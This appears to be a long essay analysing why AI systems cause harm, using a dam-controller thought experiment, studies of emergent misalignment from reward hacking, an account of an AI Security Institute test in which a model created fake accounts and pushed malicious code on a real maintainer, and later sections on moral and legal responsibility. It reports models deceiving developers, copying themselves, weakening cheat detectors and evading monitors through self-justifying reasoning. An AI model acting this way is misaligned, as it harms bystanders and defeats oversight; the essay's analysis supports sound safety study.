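The line between a side effect and a means can be hard to draw. The self-protecting controller's plan requires only that the villagers stay away from the switch, and a locked gate would do just as well, so one could argue that the deaths are a side effect of blocking the road. But that plan works only by doing something to the villagers, whereas the side-effect controller's plan would work equally well if they had all moved away years ago.

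### Four tests

An engineer who arrives after the flood can't tell from the water why the controller flooded the village. She could start by checking whether the harm stops when it no longer helps the goal. Suppose she digs a channel that carries the extra water round the village and adds a little to the dam's output. The side-effect controller will use the channel. If the channel added nothing, the controller would have no reason to prefer it, and the village might flood anyway. The self-protecting controller will leave the village alone once she moves the switch to the capital, but the capital will then be at risk. The hostile controller will keep flooding the village even when this reduces the dam's output. It might stop the turbines for a day to fill the reservoir, giving up 1,920 megawatt-hours, if that made the flood deeper.

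She could also correct the objective and see whether that ends the harm. Suppose the controller earns one point per megawatt-hour, and she subtracts 25 points for every hour of flooding. The side-effect controller would then earn 75 points an hour at full flow and 80 at the safe flow, so the floods would stop.

The same penalty would not deter the self-protecting controller. Suppose there is an even chance that the villagers will switch it off for a year. A year's output at 80 megawatts is 700,800 megawatt-hours, so it would lose 350,400 points on average, while the penalty for an hour's flood is 25. The penalty would have to be about 14,000 times as large, and the controller could still look for a way to keep people from the switch without flooding. Like Bostrom's maximiser, it also has a reason to stop her from changing its objective. A hostile controller would resist for a similar reason,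 though it too would stop drowning people if she managed to replace its goal. This test is therefore better at detecting resistance to correction than malice.

Concealment is also weak evidence of hostility. The side-effect controller records the flood in its log like any other reading. The self-protecting controller hides the rising water because villagers who saw it would try to switch the controller off. The hostile controller probably hides it too, unless it wants them to know. Concealment shows only that a system expects opposition. Nolan describes tests by Apollo Research in which older models tried to disable oversight or deceived their developers when strongly instructed to pursue a goal. In one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed to be itself to another server and then lied about it. The researchers had supplied the goal, so the lie is not evidence of ill will towards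 them.

The last test is whether the system chooses its victims. The side-effect controller drowns whoever lives on low ground. The self-protecting controller targets anyone who can reach the switch, which would include its own engineers if they had the key. The hostile controller targets these particular villagers and pursues them if they move uphill.

| Test | Side-effect controller | Self-protecting controller | Hostile controller |
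|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm stop when it no longer helps the goal? | Yes | Yes | No, harm is the goal |
| Does a corrected objective end it? | Yes | Yes, but it resists correction | Yes, but it resists correction |
| Does it conceal what it does? | No | Yes | Usually |
| Does it choose its victims? | No | Yes, for what they can do | Yes, for who they are |

The self-protecting controller looks hostile on three of the four tests, though its goal contains no malice. Only the first test distinguishes it from a hostile agent. That test requires changing the situation and watching what happens, so it is little use to a villager whose house is flooding.

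Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. In a post on its research from the summer of 2026, Anthropic recalls that a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. A maintainer decides which changes a software project accepts. The agent published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into reversing his decision. It attacked him because he had the power to accept the code, so the harm to his reputation was a means to that end, though a reader could reasonably have concluded that the article's author bore a grudge.

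The first test is hard to apply even to a well-documented case. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI that broke into Hugging Face got everything it was looking for and then went back to its exam. An intruder trying to hurt the company would have had reason to continue. But many of the agents seem not to have stopped by choice, so the fact that they stopped is weak evidence about their goals.

A side-effect controller can also become a self-protecting one without any change to its objective. It only has to learn that the villagers have a switch and plan far enough ahead for the switch to matter. This is another case of instrumental convergence, and it means a system with a harmless record may start concealing things and choosing victims simply because it has become more capable.

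### Whether the difference matters

Yudkowsky once used the word "hostile" for systems with no malice. In March 2003, in the mailing-list discussion that contains his earliest known mention of paperclips, he described one as "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". His example was AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that chooses whatever actions promise the most reward, within fixed limits on computing time and program length. In a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", a line that Caplan later quoted in part. The two descriptions are compatible because "unalterably hostile" refers to how such a machine would treat people and how little anyone could do to change that, rather than to its reasons, which are the subject of the 2008 line.

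What an engineer must repair depends on why the controller does harm. A penalty for flooding fixes the side-effect controller. The self-protecting controller must be changed so that it doesn't resist being switched off, perhaps by making it uncertain about its own goal, as Russell proposes. The hostile controller needs a new goal, and somebody should find out how it got the old one. An engineer who mistakes self-protection for a side effect will add a penalty, see the river stay low for a few weeks and wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

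A controller's reasons for causing harm also affect whether threats and bargains could work. Threatening to switch off the self-protecting controller would backfire, because that threat is what makes it attack. A promise to leave the switch alone might work better. If the controller believed the promise, it would have nothing to gain from a flood, but the villagers would have given up their only control over the dam. The side-effect controller may not represent the villagers, in which case neither threats nor promises will affect it and somebody has to change the numbers. A hostile agent can be easier to deter than either controller if it has other aims. Human enemies usually want to survive as well as to win, and deterrence depends on that. A controller whose only aim was to drown villagers would accept only bargains that let it drown some of them.

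Blame also depends on this difference. If the flood was a side effect or a means to another goal, an investigator will look at whoever chose the objective, trained the controller or placed the switch. If drowning people was the goal, she must also ask whether somebody gave the controller that goal on purpose.

The controllers differ in whether the villagers might still escape before the flood. The villagers can move uphill from the side-effect controller and surrender the switch to the self-protecting one, but the hostile controller will come after them. The opposing argument, that the villagers drown in every version, is true but leaves out this time before the flood.

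These escapes would not work against a sufficiently powerful maximiser. People could not get away from a machine that used every atom within reach for paperclips, and surrendering the switch would not make their atoms any less useful. It would then make little practical difference to the victims whether the machine was misdirected or hostile, except that a hostile agent might be worse, since it could keep people alive to make them suffer. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do that. The distinction therefore matters most for systems that people can still repair, avoid or bargain with, which includes every system built so far.

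### Cheating that spreads

The distinction would also matter less if misdirected systems tended to become hostile. The best-known evidence that they might comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which Anthropic published in November 2025. The study examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

Researchers took a language model that had not yet been trained by reward and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reward on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude, choosing tasks on which they knew these methods would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. They did not reward any other kind of misconduct, yet the model's results on all their tests for misconduct got sharply worse when it learned to cheat.

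When the researchers asked the model simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. When they asked it to help with software for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the software 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in chat-style conversations, made the model behave well in those conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

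The researchers then repeated the training and told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Practising the cheats doesn't easily explain the difference in damage, since the model practised them both with and without permission. Permission changed what the cheating implied about the kind of agent that does it. In the text that language models learn from, people who break rules in one place often break them elsewhere, so a model rewarded for breaking one rule may also pick up the rest of that character. Anthropic compares this to Edmund in *King Lear*, whom other people call base because his parents were unmarried, and who decides to live up to the name. Permission breaks the association between cheating and being a rule-breaker in general.

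Weakening the detection software resembles the self-protecting controller's behaviour, because a model that cheats does better if nobody can detect it. But the model gained no reward for it in that evaluation, so the harm continued where it no longer helped with the goal the model had been training on. By the first test, that counts towards hostility. The behaviour could equally be a habit carried over from training, or the model could have been playing the part of a cheat. The results don't show that it valued harming anyone for its own sake.

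The study also doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers taught the model about the cheats and then picked tasks where the cheats would work, which is a sensible way to study the effect but makes it more likely to appear. The cause is also very different from the one in the paperclip story. Bostrom's machine attacks people because it calculates that this will produce more paperclips, whereas a language model may come to behave like an enemy because it has read a great deal about enemies. Greater optimisation pressure would not by itself cause that. One sentence giving the model permission to cheat prevented most of it, and nobody would expect that to work on a maximiser.

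### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A second piece of evidence comes from a routine evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during the evaluation on 28 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

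The challenge was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network that AISI had built. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, which made an honest solution very difficult and perhaps impossible. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 found that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code. It searched for a project that the machine might download software from, and chose one whose developers were not involved in the test.

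In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to that project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When the maintainer objected, it replied, "I don't think your warning is fair." It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

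AISI accepted part of the responsibility, saying its own "design choices and specific configurations" had to some degree enabled what happened. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

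Mythos 5's attack resembles the self-protecting controller's flood. It chose the maintainer as its victim because of the access it believed his project could provide, and nothing suggests that it cared who he was. It deceived him because he would otherwise have refused. It turned to outsiders only after its permitted attempts had failed. The natural defence is that it made a mistake of fact, since it called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI could not yet tell how far the model had believed this.

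### Telling the model that its target was real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested that defence by replaying the attack. A model working on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary, because the full record grows too long for it to process. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, inserting up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation, where its actions could not affect anyone. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no insertions to all 16.

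They used the same summaries to ask the model directly about its situation. With about four added statements, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 statements it continued the attack in every replay.

Only a direct prohibition made much difference. When the researchers supplemented the 16 statements with a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. They find even three worrying, although an evaluator would normally put such a rule in the instructions, not in a summary. The contrast between 25 and three is more informative, because it shows that Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a rule against attacking the maintainer, while telling it that he was a real person was not enough to stop it.

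The replays may exaggerate the problem, because they begin with an attack already under way. A model that reads in its own summary that it has spent hours preparing an attack may continue it, much as the models in the BioBlue tests seemed to copy their earlier moves. A separate set of 100 simulated challenges avoids this by starting from failed attempts at the permitted target, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of those runs.

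The models gave reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers judged 15 kinds of them clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project written for AI coding assistants, though many human developers keep one. In 17 per cent it treated a rule against harming bystanders as evidence that there were none, arguing that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on one.

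All of Mythos 5's invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let it carry on. It also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so poor reasoning ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish, though they have no access to the training and say their evidence is indirect.

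If they are right, Mythos 5 was misdirected and not hostile, but its self-deception makes that harder to establish from outside. The test for concealment assumes that a system's private reasoning contains the truth it hides from other people. If a model has persuaded itself that no real people are involved, it will have nothing incriminating to hide. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

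### Restraint and its causes

The results for other models vary widely. In the 100 challenges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

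Models can have low attack rates for very different reasons. When Opus 5 didn't attack, it mainly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't attack, they mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it didn't attack. GPT-5.5 is as safe as Opus 5.5 if judged only by its record of attacks. But a controller that doesn't flood the village only because the floodgate has jammed will flood it once somebody repairs the gate, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models held back by practical obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier.

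Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. AISI's caution seems right, since its data can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the same models in runs where they suspect a test and runs where they don't would be a direct check, but models that nearly always suspect one would leave very few runs without suspicion to compare.

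## Who is morally responsible for harm that nobody intended

People can deserve blame for harm they never meant to cause. A man who drives home drunk and hits a cyclist didn't intend to hit anybody, but few people would excuse him for that reason. The good intentions of Bostrom's programmers therefore don't settle whether they are to blame for what their machine does.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that you are to blame for a harm only if you had some control over what happened and knew, or could have known, the facts that mattered. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. A drunk driver has no such excuse, because he chose to drive and knew that drink makes a crash more likely.

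Once the paperclip maximiser starts converting steelworks, its makers can no longer stop it, and they never knew it would go that far. The machine meets the two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, better than they do, because it picks its plan from many alternatives and knows exactly what it is doing. Yet most people would hesitate to blame it. Its score has no term for people, so moral reasons could not influence it, and it is hard to see what would count as punishing it. If neither the makers nor the machine can be blamed, there is a **responsibility gap**, a case in which harm warrants blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

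Whether there is a responsibility gap depends heavily on the makers. Bostrom's version leaves no survivors to assign blame, so suppose instead that three people each build the same paperclip machine, and each time it kills a thousand people before someone stops it. The unlucky maker worked before anyone had described such a failure, and tested the machine as carefully as any competent colleague would have. The warned maker had read about similar failures but went ahead, thinking this machine would probably be safe. The malicious maker wanted the thousand people dead, and chose paperclips as the goal because he knew the machine would kill them in pursuing it. The machine is a misdirected system in all three cases, so any difference in blame must come from differences between the makers.

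### Machines that go on learning

People normally hold you responsible if you use a candle properly and still burn your house down, but they hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains the difference by control. Users know what a candle normally does, so they can control it, but they don't know to expect an explosion.

Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement because they keep changing after they leave the factory. A lift in an office tower, for example, might learn passengers' habits by trial and error and one day strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this or programmed the lift to avoid it, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that people must either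 give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a growing class of harms for which blaming anybody would be unjust.

In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he treats this as a separate point. It is the most important point for a manufacturer that has been warned. Matthias also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But a company that installs 1,000 of them can expect about 30 to fall short, and it can decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. It can be responsible without knowing which lifts will fall short, just as a drunk driver can be responsible without knowing whom he will hit.

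*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a harder case, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources; it hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. If the manufacturers told the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to the officer who sent it into battle. The officer is then like a gunner firing long-range artillery, who accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would be taking the blame for decisions he didn't control. The machine is the remaining candidate, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish it, because punishment requires a being whose suffering could move other people to pity.

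Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible, so nobody has to find a single culprit.

Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers to explain how an agent can make real choices without being responsible for them, but the comparison seems to count against him. If a commander sends ten-year-olds into a village, hardly anyone blames him less because the children decided for themselves whom to shoot. Sparrow could answer that people blame the commander for sending the children and not for each particular death, and he accepts that others can share responsibility for the circumstances in which an agent acts. But then a maker who was warned is to blame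 for releasing the machine, and so is a malicious one. The responsibility gap would cover only the blame for particular deaths.

### Carelessness and bad luck

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) focuses on the decision to release a machine. In one example, an engineer builds a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict and releases it without trying to find out what might go wrong. It injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. She would be more to blame if she had known the risk was high, and more still if she had wanted the injuries. On this view, a maker who was warned is to blame if going ahead was careless, and a malicious maker is to blame in any case.

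Königs doesn't deny that responsibility gaps exist, but argues that they can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Those who believe that learning machines create such gaps therefore have to describe conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but not if a learning machine did. The unlucky maker doesn't fit that description, because a careful engineer whose bridge collapsed for an unforeseeable reason would be blameless too. In one of Matthias's own examples, a technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame and society bears the loss, although the vehicle needn't have learned anything.

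Königs also thinks any remaining gaps are fairly harmless, because careless people would still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment, and so have reasons to take care. This is right as far as justice goes, but it assumes that others can tell the three makers apart. A warned maker has a strong reason to pretend to be an unlucky one, and this gets easier as machines get more complicated.

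Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that Königs can't accept that a responsibility gap exists and then dismiss it. Champagne argues that such a gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is, because people need to be able to assign responsibility. Champagne also denies that carelessness can explain what a truly autonomous robot does. If such a robot spontaneously murdered innocent people, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it, because nothing the builders did would have caused that particular decision.

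Champagne's argument is difficult to apply to a paperclip maximiser, which kills because of a goal that came from its makers or from the training they gave it. Champagne grants that a robot wasn't truly autonomous if its manufacturer demonstrably had some input into the deed, so the maximiser seems to fall outside the argument. Champagne's remedy is that people can refuse to release autonomous robots, or insist beforehand that those who release them answer for the results. But if people can refuse, they control the release, and Königs blames careless engineers for the release.

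*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The three makers suggest why separating knowledge from control is useful. They all lose control of the machine at the same stage, so what they knew and wanted before they switched it on can explain why one deserves more blame than another, but the loss of control can't.

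The unlucky maker is blameless, but may still owe something to the families of the dead. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, people would rightly think badly of him. Kiener infers that anyone who causes a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did everything they should have. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care.

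This would meet one of Sparrow's demands. Sparrow thinks respect for enemy soldiers requires somebody to be responsible for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who and why. Königs thinks saving a single life matters far more than expressing respect. Kiener offers the relatives an answer without requiring anybody to be guilty, although after a thousand deaths they may want more than an answer. Kiener also thinks AI produces too many answerable people rather than too few. For a self-driving lorry, they might include the software engineers, the testers, the officials who checked it against the rules, the designers of its alerts and the person in the cab.

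### Blaming the machine, or the company

Others would assign some of the blame to the machine. Tigard (2021) explores in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* how people might hold AI systems responsible, and a companion paper, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. People already fine companies, even though companies don't feel remorse. But Tigard notes that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that is generally more intelligent than humans, such as the maximiser.

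Part of this dispute is about what "responsible" means. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly concerned with who deserves punishment, and Kiener with who must explain and justify what happened. A machine might be responsible in one sense and not in another. For instance, it could be the real author of a lethal plan without being able to suffer for it.

The philosopher Christian List compared AI systems with companies in 2021. A company can have goals and act on reasons that no single employee holds, and people blame it as well as its staff. List argued tentatively that an AI system could also be a responsible agent under certain conditions. The maximiser looks like a poor candidate because, even if it predicted people's moral judgements perfectly, it would treat those judgements only as obstacles. A company can at least change a policy because somebody has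 shown that it is wrong.

A group of people and machines is a better candidate for blame. One team may know that training has rewarded cheating, and another may know that nobody is running the monitors, while no single person knows enough to see the danger. Blaming the organisation makes sense because it could have arranged for the two teams to talk. But this doesn't excuse anyone who did know of the danger, so a maker who was warned and the company they work for can both be to blame.

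The comparison with companies also depends on having people to question. In July 2026 Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* published the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the Hindu idol and the river, have always acted through human officeholders. Legal authorities can find, question and replace these people. Some AI agents have no identifiable developer or deployer, so holding such an agent responsible would identify it as the culprit but leave its victims with no person to question.

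### Who ends up with the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on who gets blamed than on who deserves it. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person, usually the nearest operator, who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

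The OpenAI staff on call were wrong to let the test continue in June. They would be easy to blame, but their decision was only one of many that led to the break-in, including decisions about how to train the model and which safeguards to remove.

People less directly involved in operating a system are often harder to hold to account. According to *Find the Gap*, people inside an autonomous system's organisation rarely hold roles in which those harmed by the system could make them answer for it. Talk of a responsibility gap can make this worse, because a company that says nobody could have foreseen the harm also discourages people from looking for someone who did.

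Responsibility gaps may exist despite this objection, because an unlucky maker may be blameless even if they are a powerful executive. But the objection is a reason to demand evidence from anyone who claims to be in that position, especially about what they knew before an operator had anything to decide.

### A tool or an enemy

Calling the machine a tool directs blame at people, because a tool has a maker and a user. Hannes Cools did this when he said of the Hugging Face attack that switching off safeguards was a human decision. Calling the machine hostile tends to shift blame onto the machine, and its makers begin to look like its first victims. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, expect courts to switch between the two descriptions, often without saying why.

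Even if a machine wanted people dead, that wouldn't excuse anyone. Suppose a prison governor releases a man who has sworn to kill his former wife, and he kills her. The man is fully responsible, but the governor is also to blame, because one person's full responsibility doesn't reduce another's blame. The man's hostility makes the governor's decision worse. Similarly, a maker who released a machine knowing that it wanted people dead would have a weaker excuse than one who released a machine that only counted paperclips.

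Calling the machine a tool can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that somebody must be at fault whenever it does damage. The careful driver whose wheel came off was using a tool, yet was blameless. The malicious maker also used his machine as a tool, but he is fully to blame for the deaths, much as a poisoner is. He would be just as much to blame if the machine had chosen every detail of the plan, though he might prefer people to blame a rogue machine instead.

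Giving a machine more independence can even increase what its owners have to answer for. Gervais and Nay point out that when people delegate a decision, the law of agency usually makes them bear the risk of how their agent uses its discretion. This rule determines who bears a loss, not who is guilty, but the moral point behind it is that someone who hands a decision to a machine has chosen not to make it, and can reasonably be asked to explain that choice.

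### Whether published warnings remove the excuse of surprise

A maker who had been warned might say that nobody predicted this particular disaster. Whether that is true depends on how specifically one describes the disaster. Wiener predicted in 1960 that a machine would pursue its stated purpose at its owner's expense. Nobody predicted that hundreds of agents would meet on a shared server and then break into Hugging Face, but nobody ever predicts events in such detail. A fairer test is whether someone who took the existing warnings seriously would have done something likely to help.

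By this test, old and general warnings do little to weaken the excuse. A developer who reads Bostrom's paper learns that a goal can be wrong in ways the people who set it don't notice, but not which goal or what to check. Evidence about systems like the developer's own weakens the excuse much more. In 50 trials, Gervais and Nay put obstacles in the way of AI agents, and although some gave up, none replaced its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and other constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that as such results accumulate, people who deploy these systems can less plausibly claim not to know how they behave.

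Someone who was warned about a specific system has almost no excuse when it causes harm. OpenAI had such a warning before the attack. It also already had monitors meant to catch roughly this kind of behaviour, but it wasn't running them on the test.

The best defence for a warned maker is that the experts disagree. Thorstad and Gallow doubt the argument that advanced AI would seek power to a catastrophic extent, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary testing to catch over-literal machines early. A developer who finds them persuasive is not careless merely for rejecting Yudkowsky's conclusions. But these critics don't deny that trained systems cheat and sometimes deceive, so a developer who relies on them has a better excuse for not foreseeing human extinction than for not foreseeing a break-in. Their work also doesn't justify skipping the checks, because someone who sees only a 1 per cent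 chance that a machine will kill a thousand people is still accepting ten deaths on average.

Developers can't plead ignorance if they chose not to read the warnings. Tigard observes that the usual reply to such a plea is "you should have known", which assumes the person could have found out. The unlucky maker is blameless because the information didn't exist. By 2026, that defence has become hard to use for failures people have already documented, though developers can still use it for new ones.

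Knowing about a risk doesn't always make it wrong to take. Surgeons operate knowing that some patients will die, and they aren't to blame if the operation was worth the risk and they took proper care. Testing a model's hacking skills can also be worth some risk, since people need to know what it can do before it is released. The UK AI Security Institute therefore had a good reason to run its test. But the test was running eight days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the institute's staff already knew what had happened, they also needed a good reason to leave the test connected to the internet.

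## Who is legally liable

A civil court can order a company to pay for harm without finding that anyone acted maliciously. A criminal court usually needs proof of **mens rea**, the state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, that a law requires for guilt. This requirement is hard to apply to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Some of the agents wrote that they probably had no permission to break in, but no court can put them on trial. Nobody has shown that any of OpenAI's staff, who can be tried, wanted the break-in or knew about it at the time.

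*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make it read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

### Breaking in on purpose

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Four of its offences could apply to a break-in like this one.

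| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information, (a)(2) | Intent | No damage needed |
| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending the code | Intent |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intent | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intent | None needed |

The clause on reckless damage applies only to someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage as a result. It would not cover a company that recklessly switched off its AI's safeguards but did not intend the AI to break into anything. The Act also defines "damage" narrowly, as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying private data without altering it may not qualify.

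Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says the defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the definition in the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, which requires only that a person consciously ignore a substantial and unjustified risk. Recklessness by either definition would still not satisfy the federal Act, which requires intentional access.

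Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not be looking at a charge under the Act as it stands. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

Britain may have a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the relevant British Act dates from 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can do such harm.

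### The Morris worm

The best-known precedent also involves a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and tried to make the worm unobtrusive. Before copying itself, it checked whether the computer already had a copy. Programmers could have blocked it by making their machines always answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

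Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would ask computers whether they already had a copy. It copied itself anyway after every seventh yes, so a computer that answered yes 700 times would have received 100 extra copies. Many machines crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Wiener had warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to stop them in time.

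Morris appealed against his conviction, arguing that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1984 version of the Act had required knowledge of both the access and the harm. Congress rewrote the offence in 1986 to require intent, which the new wording mentioned only once, before the access. Morris had meant to get into other people's computers, and that was enough to convict him. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

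*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues that the case could support a prosecution of an AI company. The lawyers argue that it could be reckless to give a very capable model the task of exploiting software flaws while its safeguards are off and it has some connection to the outside. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, in which a court let a claim under the Act proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car.

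They may well be right about recklessness. But Porsche meant to reach the car, and Morris wrote his worm to guess strangers' passwords, whereas OpenAI put its agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them away from other people's computers. The defence could also cite the Morris opinion, which quotes a Senate report saying that Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The precedent would work much better against somebody who released a paperclip maximiser to break into a few computers, but didn't expect it to break into all of them.

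Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that companies can no longer deny knowledge once agents have broken out several times. This is persuasive up to a point, but repeated incidents are better evidence that a company was careless than that it intended the next one. A carmaker, for example, knows that some of its cars will kill people, but that doesn't make it a murderer. An executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but it didn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

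### Lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said soon after the incident that his company would not take legal action for the time being. The federal Act allows victims to sue within two years if, for example, they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding to the attack. But a victim must show that the defendant violated the Act, which again raises the question of intent. Congress also barred suits under the Act for negligent software design, the most obvious alternative.

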